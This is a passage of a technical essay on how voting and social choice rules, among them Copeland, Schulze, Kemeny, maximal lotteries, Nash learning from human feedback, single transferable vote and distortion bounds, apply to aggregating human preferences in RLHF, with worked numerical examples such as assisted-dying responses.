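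The main objection to these rules is that a narrow majority can override a large minority on every question. Suppose 12 of 23 evaluators share one moral outlook, the other 11 share the opposite one, and each group unanimously favours a different response to every prompt. Over a thousand prompts, a Condorcet-consistent rule then picks the larger group's favourite every time. Legislators can trade votes across issues, but evaluators can't when the votes on each prompt are counted separately. The minority also can't change the result by caring more, because a majority contest depends only on which side is larger.

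The Borda count does no better when there are only two responses per prompt, because it then becomes a majority vote. It can protect the 11 only if the developer also sampled a compromise that most of the 12 rank second. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes rules that aim to represent groups in proportion to their size. A parameter β controls how strongly these rules optimise, and the paper shows that they violate pairwise majority consistency at every finite β and satisfy it only as β tends to infinity.

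### Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny

The Copeland rule ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the 23-evaluator example, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so each option wins once and all three tie. The rule cannot break the cycle because it ignores the size of each victory.

Ranked pairs uses the sizes and, as the first section showed, produces the ranking BCA.

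The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose between draft group statements, ranks one option above another if its strongest chain of victories to that option is stronger than the strongest chain back. A chain's strength is the margin of its narrowest victory. A beats B by 1 vote, so its chain to B has strength 1. B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so B's chain to A has strength 3, and B ranks above A. The same comparison puts B above C and C above A, which again gives BCA.

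The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. In the example, BCA contradicts 30 of the 69 comparisons, the Borda order CBA contradicts 33, and the instant-runoff order ABC contradicts 36.

These three rules agree here because, in a cycle of three options, each overrides the narrowest majority. Using any of them would train the model to decline to discuss the ethics of assisted dying, based on a cycle that one changed ballot could remove. With four or more options, the rules can pick different winners.

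### How majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Halpern and colleagues say that the developers of many prominent systems deliberately record only which response the majority prefers in each pair. The effect of this follows from how the Borda score is defined. A response y's Borda score is the average, over the sampled rival responses z, of p(y, z), the share of people who prefer y to z.

Majority labelling replaces each share with 1 if most people prefer y and with 0 if most prefer z. The average is then the share of rivals that y beats by a majority, which is its Copeland score. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Copeland score.

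In the five-evaluator example, the cleaned labels put A above B, A above C and B above C. The winner changes from B to A, although nobody has changed their mind and the training code is the same. The cleaning removes all the influence of the two people who rank A last, which had been enough to block A.

With the 23 ballots, the cleaned labels form a perfect cycle and the best fit gives all three responses the same score. Training then favours none of them, so how often the model gives each one depends on its original behaviour.

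Xiao and colleagues showed that RLHF is Condorcet-consistent if a single evaluator labels each comparison, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). This seems to contradict the link between reward training and Borda, but a single label is the majority only of the labels collected for that pair, and it need not match the majority of the population. If a randomly drawn evaluator judges each pair in the 23-evaluator example, C wins both its comparisons 28 per cent of the time, B 27 per cent and A 18 per cent, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining cases. C's expected number of wins is 25/23, which is its Borda points divided by the number of evaluators. Over many such draws, single labels therefore produce the Borda order.

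### Losses designed to imitate Copeland and Kemeny

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change the loss function. An and colleagues designed one loss to imitate the Kemeny rule and another to imitate Copeland. For a pair of responses, let m be the majority margin as a share of the population, and let Δ be the difference between their scores. Apart from a constant, the average Soft Kemeny loss for the pair is:

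−m · σ(Δ/τ)

As τ shrinks, σ approaches a step function that is 1 when Δ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The total loss then equals the number of contradicted comparisons, which is what the Kemeny rule minimizes. An and colleagues proved that in this limit the best fit gives a Kemeny ranking if the reward model can represent one, and otherwise the best ranking it can represent.

The Soft Copeland loss uses a different S-shaped curve and adds a penalty on large gaps:

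−m · tanh(β · (σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2) · Δ²

For this loss, the best gap for any single pair provably has the sign the majority favours. The link to the Copeland rule is weaker with several options. The second theorem shows that a score computed from the fitted model counts the contests each response wins according to the model's own scores, and those wins may not match the population's majorities.

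The formula does not reproduce the Copeland rule, because the margin m still multiplies the curve. The contest between C and A therefore counts seven times as much as the one between A and B, whereas the Copeland rule counts them equally. When the curve is steep, the loss favours the Kemeny ranking, BCA. When the penalty is strong enough to keep all gaps small, the curve is nearly straight and the fitted scores are proportional to each option's summed margins (4 for C, 2 for B and −6 for A), which gives the Borda order, CBA. Neither result is Copeland's three-way tie, so majority labelling is the surer way to obtain the Copeland rule.

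An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, with one free score per option and no language model. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry training did. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable but was sensitive to near-ties. When the comparisons mixed several hidden contexts, Bradley–Terry training often missed the Condorcet winner, while Soft Kemeny always found it. The Kemeny and Copeland rules both pick the Condorcet winner, so finding it doesn't show which of the two rules a loss implements.

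Training a large model this way could be harder. The Bradley–Terry loss has its largest gradients on pairs that the model has badly misordered. Under Soft Kemeny, the gradient shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows in either direction, so a confident mistake gets almost no correction. An and colleagues do not claim that training would reach the best fit. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn more generally that soft constraints in learned voting mechanisms may fail silently.

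### How likely cycles are in theory

The choice among majority rules matters only if some preferences lack a Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also showed that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking for cycles of three is enough.

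With three responses, a population can divide among six possible rankings. In a simulation that treated every division as equally likely, Liu and colleagues found that about 6 per cent produced a cycle. The probability rises quickly with the number of responses, n. If at least three evaluators each pick a ranking completely at random, it is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The same form of bound holds under the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. There, each response has a weight, and a person builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses in proportion to their weights. The theorem requires every weight to stay between two fixed positive bounds as n grows.

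A Condorcet winner also becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows, though more slowly. With three evaluators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it. In a long enough list, even the favourite under the Luce model can lose a majority comparison to at least one other response almost every time.

Liu and colleagues' assumptions support a narrower claim than their conclusion that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. Under the Luce model, a random person prefers response y to response z with probability λ_y/(λ_y + λ_z), where λ_y and λ_z are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. If the weights differ, majorities in a large enough population prefer the response with the larger weight in each pair, so they never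 cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a fixed number of people judge an ever longer list of responses, many of them nearly equal in popularity.

This is still relevant to RLHF, where few people may judge any one prompt. But it shows only that small panels produce cycles, not that a society's moral views are cyclic. The model also excludes the shared structure in Black's theorem, under which voters who order the options along one line cannot produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues cite a cycle in real-world data, but one case is little evidence of how often cycles occur in recorded ballots.

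### Maximal lotteries

All the rules so far pick a winner or leave a tie. A maximal lottery instead gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities beats it in expected majority margin. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

It is the solution of a game between two players. Each player secretly picks a response, and the player whose response the majority prefers wins points from the other equal to the margin of that majority. In the 23-evaluator example, A wins 1 point against B, B wins 3 against C, and C wins 7 against A. The game is like rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes. A player who always picks the same response will lose to an opponent who notices.

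A player who picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c expects to win:

- 7c − b against A
- a − 3c against B
- 3b − 7a against C

The player is safe from every opponent if none of these is negative. That is possible only if all three are zero, so b = 7c and a = 3c. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. The model would decline 64 per cent of the time, argue for a position 27 per cent of the time and survey the arguments, which is the Borda winner, only 9 per cent of the time.

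In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If one evaluator changes their ranking from ACB to CAB, C's margin over A grows from 7 to 9, and the lottery becomes A 3/13, B 9/13 and C 1/13. C's probability falls from 9.1 to 7.7 per cent even though an evaluator now ranks it higher. The rule therefore fails the probabilistic form of monotonicity, under which ranking an option higher should never reduce its chance of winning.

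Maximal lotteries handle exact clones well. If the developer adds a paraphrase of B that every evaluator ranks just behind the original, the paraphrase gets probability zero and the rest of the lottery stays the same, whereas the Borda winner changes from C to B. Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate clones can still affect the lottery, however close the approximation. Suppose one of the 12 people who prefer A to B likes a new wording of B better than A, and a majority slightly prefers the new wording to the old one. The new wording then beats every other option and gets all the probability.

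According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies adapted versions of the main conditions of Arrow's theorem. The conditions have to be adapted because maximal lotteries do not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives in its ordinary sense. In one example, A is certain to win when only A and B are on the ballot, but adding C makes B more than twice as likely to win as A.

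### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the same game into a training method. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle because it never has to give each response a single score. The developer then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

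max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that, for a single prompt, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses pick one at random. Halpern and colleagues report that, under one model of noisy choices, the equilibrium also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on welfare.

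There are far too many possible responses to solve the game exactly, so the policy learns by playing against versions of itself. In one algorithm by Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the original model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in simpler self-play and proposed a more stable version. In practice, a penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, so the trained probabilities would not exactly match the maximal lottery.

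Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends much less on which responses the developer sampled than a reward model does. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that, when preferences are cyclic, the RLHF solution depends on which comparisons are in the dataset. For instance, the 23 evaluators' Borda winner changed with how often the original model declined to answer, but their maximal lottery would stay the same as long as all three responses remained available.

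Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared RLHF and self-play training on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour out of red, blue and green, and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons per test. On the five-ballot pattern, the RLHF model almost always gave the Borda winner, and the self-play model almost always gave the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed the third colour, the RLHF model switched to the majority's favourite and the self-play model didn't change. On a symmetrical cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour. The tests show that the theory can work in a real language model, but one-word answers to a single prompt are much easier than moral questions.

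### Fairness and consistency of random answers

Munos and colleagues defend random answers with the example of a population split into three almost equal groups whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, the Nash solution gives the three responses in nearly equal proportions. RLHF always gives the same response, and a tiny change in group sizes can switch it to another. When there is no principled way to choose a single winner, choosing at random at least avoids presenting one response as the public's view when it won only because of who happened to be sampled.

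However, the lottery's probabilities need not match the share of people who put each option first. In the 23-evaluator example, 26 per cent put C first, but the model gives C only 9 per cent of the time. The probabilities can also change abruptly. If one evaluator switches from CAB to CBA, B beats both rivals, which ends the cycle, and B's probability jumps from 64 to 100 per cent.

Liu and colleagues describe Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. They proved that, without ties, the solution randomises between responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A minority of 49 per cent therefore gets nothing when the other 51 per cent are united. Randomness protects people in a cycle of shifting majorities, but most moral or religious minorities are not in that position.

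Random answers also treat like cases differently. If two people ask the same question about assisted dying for the same reasons, one could receive an argument for a position and the other a refusal to discuss it. A lottery can be a fair way to allocate something that only one person can have, such as a donated kidney, but a model can give everyone the same answer. People can also ask again, and someone who wants response A has an 80 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in five independent attempts. The lottery therefore offers little to evaluators who think the model should never argue for a position on assisted dying.

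A developer could draw once for each user and keep the result, which would stop the model from contradicting itself to the same person. Different users could still get different answers. On a matter of taste, this variety does little harm and may be welcome. But someone who will act on the model's advice, and who received the less common answer, could reasonably ask for a better justification than the draw.

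## Proofs about the single transferable vote and the choice of several principles

Neither the majority rules nor a lottery among the answers protects a minority from a united majority. A developer choosing a list of principles can do more for a minority, because different groups can each get a principle onto the list. The single transferable vote (STV), which Irish and Maltese voters use to elect members of parliament, shares out places this way.

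### How the count works

Voters rank the options, and the developer decides how many places, k, to fill. With N ballots, the usual quota is the one that the London barrister H. R. Droop proposed in 1868:

Q = ⌊N/(k + 1)⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. Q is the smallest whole number of votes that no more than k options can reach at once. The count then runs as follows:

1. Each ballot counts as one vote for its first choice.
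2. Every option with at least Q votes takes a place.
3. If such an option has V votes and V is more than Q, the surplus moves to its supporters' next choices. Each of its ballots moves on at (V − Q)/V of its value.
4. If places remain and no other option has Q votes, the count eliminates the option with the fewest votes and moves its ballots to their next remaining choices.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all k places are full.

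With one place, Q is a bare majority and the rule becomes instant runoff. With two places and the 23 evaluators, Q is 8. B has nine first choices and A has eight, so both win places in the first round, and C, the Borda winner, does not win one.

Tideman (1995), in *The Single Transferable Vote*, uses an example with two political parties to show why surpluses matter. In terms of principles, suppose 100 people are filling three places. D and E protect users' autonomy, and R and S guard against harm. The ballots are 24 DERS, 23 EDSR, 32 RSDE and 21 SRED, so 53 people rank both harm principles above both autonomy principles. The quota is 26. R has 32 votes and takes a place, and its surplus of 6 moves to S, which then has 27 and also takes a place. D beats E to the third. Thomas Hare, who popularised STV in the 1850s, used a larger quota, N/k rounded down, which here is 33. No option reaches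 it, so S is eliminated, and the majority gets only one of the three places.

STV is a family of rules that can produce different results from the same ballots. Tideman gives an example with 80 ballots and three places to fill, in which three methods of transferring surpluses agree on the first two places but each give the third to a different option. One method passes on only the ballots that created the surplus, another passes on a share of every ballot the option holds, and the last uses up the same amount of each supporter's vote. Tideman found that such differences in real elections usually depended on very few votes.

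### Proportionality for solid coalitions

A group of voters is a solid coalition for a set of options if every member ranks everything in the set above everything outside it, even if they disagree about the order within the set. The philosopher Michael Dummett introduced proportionality for solid coalitions in 1984. This condition requires that a solid coalition of at least ℓ quotas get at least ℓ options from its set, or the whole set if the set has fewer than ℓ options.

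*The Expanding Approvals Rule* (Aziz and Lee, 2017) illustrates this with nine voters and three places, which makes the quota 3. Suppose three evaluators rank the same four privacy principles at the top, each with a different first choice, while the other six rank the same three safety principles at the top. The condition gives the privacy group one place and the safety group two. The privacy group gets its place even though its members never agreed on a common candidate.

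The proof that STV meets the condition relies on a coalition's votes staying within its set while any option in the set is still in the running. Each option that wins uses up only one quota, so if fewer than ℓ options from the set have won, the coalition still has at least a quota of votes. Once only one option from the set remains, it holds that quota and cannot be eliminated. Voters outside the coalition number fewer than k + 1 − ℓ quotas, so they can fill at most k − ℓ places by themselves.

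When there is only one place, the condition requires only that if more than half the voters rank the same set of options on top, the winner comes from that set. With ten places and 1,000 voters, the quota falls to 91, so any group of 91 people who agree on what matters most can put a principle on the list. Dividing the places among groups of voters makes sense for a constitution, which has many places, but not for a response to one prompt, which has only one.

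A longer list further reduces the number of voters needed to secure a principle. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Anthropic gathered suggestions from about 1,000 people for Collective Constitutional AI and reduced them to 75 principles. If the company had filled those 75 places by STV, 14 people could have secured one. That protects small minorities, but it also admits any extreme view with 14 committed supporters, so choosing the length of the list is also a moral decision.

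The condition also doesn't protect groups that are almost solid. Suppose one of the three privacy supporters ranks the most popular safety principle first and the privacy principles next. The solid coalition then has only two members, so the condition guarantees it nothing. STV still gives the group a place here, but Brill and Peters (2023) proved in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* that STV can fail a stronger condition that covers such groups. Aziz and Lee's own rule meets that stronger condition. It counts each voter's first choice, then the first two, then the first three, and selects an option once its supporters' remaining votes add up to a full quota. According to *Proportionality in Practice*, by Bardal, Brill and colleagues, solid coalitions of the required size rarely occur in local Scottish elections, so the gap matters in practice.

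### Clones

Adding a paraphrase of B changed the Borda winner from C to B, but it doesn't change the winner under instant runoff. Suppose five of the nine BCA evaluators rank the original wording first and four rank the paraphrase first, with the other wording second. In the first count, A has eight votes, C six, B five and the paraphrase four. The paraphrase is eliminated and its four votes go to B. The count then continues as it did without the paraphrase, and A wins.

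*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives the general argument. Clones sit next to each other on every ballot, so when the count eliminates one, its votes go to another. When it eliminates any other option, the number of clones doesn't affect how many votes reach them. Their combined total therefore always equals what a single option in their place would have had. A refined version of ranked pairs also passes this test, but most other well-studied rules for ranked ballots fail it, as *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) notes.

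Evaluators who see no difference between two wordings may prefer to rank them equal. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) proves that only one elimination rule keeps both clone independence and a version of the majority guarantee when ballots contain ties. This rule gives a full vote to every option tied for first on a ballot.

The protection depends on the clones being exact. Suppose that two of the four evaluators who put the paraphrase first rank C second and the original wording third. When the paraphrase is eliminated, B and C get two votes each from it. That leaves B with seven votes and A and C with eight each, so B is eliminated next, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The result changes from arguing a case to surveying the arguments because two people saw a moral difference between the wordings.

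When STV fills several places, even exact clones can change the result. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, gives an election for two places in which splitting one winner into two clones changes which other option wins. Proportionality itself causes a simpler problem. If 70 of 100 people support one principle and 30 support another, a list of two contains both. If a paraphrase of the first principle is added and the 70 split evenly between the two wordings, each wording gets 35 votes. That exceeds the quota of 34, so both wordings win places and the minority's principle drops off the list. A developer who uses STV on machine-written principles would have to merge duplicates first.

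### Failures with honest ballots

Even when everyone votes honestly, STV's step-by-step elimination can also make an option lose because voters ranked it higher. This means STV is not monotonic. Suppose six voters rank the options ABC, five CAB, four BCA and two BAC. C has five first choices, against six each for A and B, so it is eliminated. Its ballots go to A, which beats B by 11 to 6. If the two BAC voters move A to the top, B has only four first choices and is eliminated instead of C. B's ballots go to C, which beats A by 9 to 8.

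In training, this would sometimes penalize an improvement. Suppose the developer's revision of response A wins over those two evaluators. A then falls from first place to second in the merged ranking, so the reward model learns to score it below C, and the language model gives it less often.

The Borda count cannot do this, since moving an option up never lowers its score, but reward training can have a similar defect. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) shows that adding a comparison in which a beats b can lower a's score. Suppose a model scores responses by multiplying a single feature by a fitted weight, and that a has 1 unit of the feature and b has 2. Adding the comparison reduces the weight, so both scores fall, though b's falls twice as far. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) proves that common methods do guarantee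 a weaker property, which is that a small update in a's favour improves its position relative to b.

Instant runoff can also fail by eliminating a compromise. Suppose four people rank three options ACB, three rank them BCA, one CAB and one CBA. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 to 4 and B by 6 to 3. It also wins the Borda count, with 11 points to A's 9 and B's 7. But C has only two first choices, so instant runoff eliminates it first and A wins. A model trained on such results would lean towards answers with strong first-choice support and away from answers that many people rank second. On assisted dying, it would tend to take a side or refuse, and would seldom survey the arguments. Critics who find the Borda count bland may welcome this, even though a majority in this example preferred C to A.

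Woodall traces the failure to a feature that STV's supporters value. The count ignores a voter's second choice until the first has been elected or eliminated, so voters can list further choices without harming their favourite. As a result, a candidate with broad second-choice support can be eliminated before that support is counted.

The same thing can happen to a list of principles. Suppose 36 people rank a contested principle a first, 34 rank b first and 30 rank c first, and all 100 rank "do not deceive the user" second. With two places, a and b both reach the quota of 34. With three places, a, b and c all reach the quota of 26. The principle that everyone supports is left off the list in both cases, even though it would beat each of the others head to head. Woodall used the two-place version of this example to prove that no rule can both satisfy proportionality for solid coalitions and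 always choose the Condorcet winner. A developer could address this by choosing widely shared principles in a separate vote and using STV only for the remaining places.

Voters can also get a better result by not voting. In the 23-evaluator example, A wins if everyone votes, although the nine BCA evaluators rank A last. If four of those nine don't submit ballots, B has five first choices, C six and A eight, so B is eliminated and C beats A by 11 to 8. The same effect can defeat an attempt to make a panel more representative. If a developer started with the 19 remaining evaluators, noticed that people with the BCA ranking were underrepresented and recruited four more, the model's answer would change from that group's second choice to its third.

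A Borda count never rewards people for abstaining, because each new ballot adds more points to an option than to anything ranked below it. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent majority rule sometimes does reward abstaining when there are four or more options.

Developers often collect judgements in batches, for example by country, and STV can choose the same winner in every batch but a different one when the batches are pooled. Woodall gives an example in which the first batch has 6 ABC, 4 BCA and 3 CBA ballots, and the second has 3 ABC, 4 BCA and 6 CBA. B wins both. In the pooled data, A and C have nine first choices each and B has eight, so B is eliminated first and C wins. Among rules that choose one winner, only those that award points by position, like the Borda count, always avoid this. Woodall notes that no such rule can be proportional for solid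 coalitions, so a developer has to give up either that proportionality or the guarantee that pooling won't change a result on which all the batches agree.

### Conflicting principles on one list

A proportional list represents people who disagree, so its principles may contradict each other. The list that STV produces from the 23 ballots includes one principle that the model should argue for a position on assisted dying and another that it should decline to discuss the ethics. STV only selects the principles, so whatever procedure applies the list must resolve the conflict when a user asks about assisted dying.

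In Constitutional AI, the developer draws principles at random to guide revisions, so the result would depend partly on chance. If a language model sees both principles at once, the result will depend on the model's own tendencies. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tests more explicit procedures. In one of them, each principle favours one of two responses or doesn't apply, and the majority of the applicable principles decides. A tie goes to whichever response comes first, so with only A and B, the order of the responses would determine the result.

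A majority vote among principles can also undo the proportionality of the list. Suppose 60 per cent of people hold one moral outlook and 40 per cent hold the opposite one, and a proportional list of ten principles has six from the majority and four from the minority. On every prompt where all ten principles apply and the two sides disagree, the majority's six principles outvote the other four, so the minority has no influence on the model's behaviour on those prompts.

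Principles that are consistent with one another can still conflict with people's verdicts on responses. Suppose three evaluators agree that a model should explain the legal routes to assisted dying if and only if adults have a right to this information and the model can give it safely.

| Evaluator | Adults have a right to it | The model can give it safely | The model should explain |
|---|---|---|---|
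| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the developer collects votes on principles, the constitution contains both premises and the model gives the explanation, but if the developer collects votes on responses, the model refuses.

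The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No procedure can guarantee a consistent result if it treats all people alike, decides every proposition by the same method and allows any consistent set of individual judgements. A developer can give priority to the premises, which gives the model reasons it can state, or to the conclusion, which gives most people the behaviour they want. STV does not solve the problem, because it ignores logical links between the options.

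People may also judge a list of principles differently from the individual principles in it. Experiments reported in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared constitutions produced by two methods. Participants showed little preference between the individual principles, but clearly preferred one method's constitutions when they read them whole. A vote on separate principles cannot record a preference between whole constitutions. The paper recommends that developers treat a machine-generated constitution as a candidate for people to discuss and ratify, and a list chosen by STV would benefit from the same step.

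### Writing a representative list

STV can choose only from principles that somebody has already written. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead use a language model to write the options during the process. Participants describe their views in their own words. The model is then asked to predict how well a given statement captures a particular person's view, and to write a statement that a group of a specified size would rate as highly as possible.

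For 100 people and five statements, the process first looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would rate highly. It assigns the statement to the 20 who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. If the model answers every query perfectly, the result satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. This means that if 20 people all rate their assigned statements below some level, there is no statement, written or unwritten, that all 20 would rate at or above that level. The guarantee covers groups that are not solid coalitions, but it requires a given rating to mean the same thing for everyone.

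Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy. They collected the views of 100 US residents, produced five statements, and asked a fresh sample of 100 to rate them. The researchers matched the raters to statements in equal groups, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", while only one rated it below the middle of the scale. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), replaced the detailed surveys with whatever text is available about each person and used GPT-4o to predict their preferences.

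The study is good evidence that a short list of statements can represent a divided public on a hard moral question. It does not show how to train a model on the list, since five statements that accurately express opposed views on abortion would still conflict as instructions. Fish and colleagues wanted each statement to express a complete viewpoint, because they found that sharing representation across several statements would favour vague, inoffensive ones. That choice makes conflict between the entries more likely when the list is used as a constitution.

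### Sharing out decisions instead of places

Another approach gives each group a share of the model's decisions. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Dominik Peters (2024) argues that merging rankings separately for each prompt, as Conitzer and colleagues proposed, lets the same majority win every time. If 60 per cent of evaluators dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them, every merged ranking counts against emojis. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports similar neglect of minority groups in a controlled study of ordinary reward training.

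Peters proposes to track each evaluator across prompts and give more weight to those who have rarely got their way. His example is a rule that the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén devised in 1894. In one version, each decision carries a load of one unit, which its supporters share equally, and the rule picks the option that keeps the highest individual total as low as possible. If six people oppose emojis and four favour them, the six win the first decision, because each of them takes on a load of 1/6, whereas each of the four would take on 1/4. A second win would bring the six to 2/6 each, which is more than 1/4, so the four win the next decision. After five prompts, the six have won three decisions and the four have won two. More generally, if 30 per cent of voters always approve at least one option in common, at least 30 per cent of the decisions will each have the approval of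 someone in that group.

Peters warns that the proportionality could be lost when the developer fits the reward model or trains the language model with it. Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish the prompts where the minority won from the rest. It is then fitted to a 60–40 split, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the emoji-free style a reward that is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the language model starts out using both styles equally, and the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of 1, training produces the same 60–40 split. If the developer cuts that weight to 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and emojis almost disappear.

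The method also needs data that most developers lack. Each label must identify its evaluator, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that the usual definitions of proportionality assume approval ballots or full rankings. Peters adds that judgements about responses mix taste and values with matters of fact. A minority that believes something false has no claim to a share of the model's factual answers. Sharing out decisions on moral questions makes the model follow one outlook on some prompts and the opposite outlook on others, so similar cases may get different answers.

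Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, asked whether a single fixed scoring rule could be proportional over time, which would avoid that inconsistency. In their model, each group i makes up a share αᵢ of the population and scores items by summing their features with weights θᵢ. The developer must choose one set of weights θ for everybody. The rule is proportional if, over many batches of items, its rankings agree with each group's on at least a share αᵢ of the pairs of items.

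Averaging the weights fails badly. If 60 per cent of people have weights exactly opposite to those of the other 40 per cent, the average points in the majority's direction and never agrees with the minority. Baharav and colleagues instead average the directions, choosing the θ that minimises

Σᵢ αᵢ · angle(θ, θᵢ)²

They proved that this angular mean always lies within (1 − αᵢ) · 180° of each group's weights. When items are spread evenly in all directions, two sets of weights agree on a share 1 − angle/180° of pairs, so the mean agrees with each group on at least a share αᵢ of pairs, which matches the group's own share. In the 60–40 case, θ lies 72° from the majority and 108° from the minority, so it agrees with them on exactly 60 and 40 per cent of pairs respectively.

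The example also shows a weakness. The two groups' directions are opposite, so the angular mean has to put weight on features that neither group cares about. It gives the disputed feature a weight of cos 72°, or 0.31, in the majority's favour, and irrelevant features a weight of 0.95. The minority agrees with 40 per cent of the rankings largely by coincidence. A random ranking would agree with everyone half the time, so the standard is easy to meet for any group smaller than half the population.

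Baharav and colleagues compared rules on people's judgements about car crashes, kidney allocation and food donations. In the original data, people's weights were similar and all the rules did almost equally well. In the crash data, even the least satisfied of 137 people agreed with about 81 per cent of the pairwise rankings. They then kept only the two features that divided people most. With those features, the angular mean still met the standard, but the ordinary average did not. The standard entitled each person to agreement on only 1/137 of the pairs, or about 0.7 per cent, and the person who did worst under the angular mean agreed with about 1.4 per cent.

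Proportional Sequential Borda performed best on the divided data. It picks the Borda winner for the top place, reduces the weight of the voters who contributed most to that item's score, and repeats for the next place. Under this rule, the least satisfied person agreed with about 22 per cent of the pairs on the same crash data. The rule achieves this by adjusting to each batch, so an item's position depends on the other items in it. A reward model has to give each response one score regardless of the other responses, so it can't adjust in this way. Baharav and colleagues proved that no fixed linear rule can guarantee proportionality within every batch, although the shortfall shrinks as batches grow.

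## Proofs about quadratic voting and strength of preference

Most of the rules so far use ballots that record which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. In quadratic voting (QV), people show how strongly they prefer an option by how many votes they buy. The case for QV depends on how much harm it does to leave out strength of preference, and on whether strong feelings should count for more.

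### What win rates leave out

Suppose a developer wants the response with the highest average utility, where utility measures how much good a response does a person on a scale from 0 to 1. Halpern and colleagues point out that win rates can reliably identify this response only if a person's chance of choosing one response over another rises linearly with the gap in utility between them. If someone who values y above z by d picked y with probability ½ + d/2, the share of people picking y would be ½ plus half the average gap, so the developer could calculate the average gap from the data.

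In the Bradley–Terry model, the line is a curve. Proofs about welfare usually give each person their own utilities u and assume that the person picks y over z with probability

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

where σ(t) is again 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and η measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. At η = 10, someone with a gap of 0.1 picks the better response 73 per cent of the time, and someone with a gap of 1 does so more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The second person has ten times as much at stake but moves the win rate only about twice as far from one half.

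Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, showed that comparison data can fail to reveal that a minority has a great deal at stake. To illustrate their construction at η = 10, suppose that 31.6 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from response h and nothing from any other response. Everyone else gets nothing from h and 0.1 from each of the others. Response h then wins half its comparisons with each of the other responses, which also tie with one another. Yet the average utility of h is about 0.32, while that of each other response is about 0.07. The data would look the same if any other response had been the valuable one, so with one comparison per person no rule can find h except by luck. The students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant were a minority of this kind.

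### How much welfare each rule can lose

The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, between the highest average utility that any response offers and the average utility of what the rule chooses. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 5 means that the rule sometimes achieves only a fifth of the available welfare. The known bounds depend on the quantity

K = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

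which is close to 1 when η is near zero, close to η/2 when η is large, and almost exactly 5 at η = 10.

| Rule | Distortion is at least | Distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | K | – |
| Maximal lotteries | K | K |
| Borda count | about η | 2K |
| Copeland | about η | 2K |

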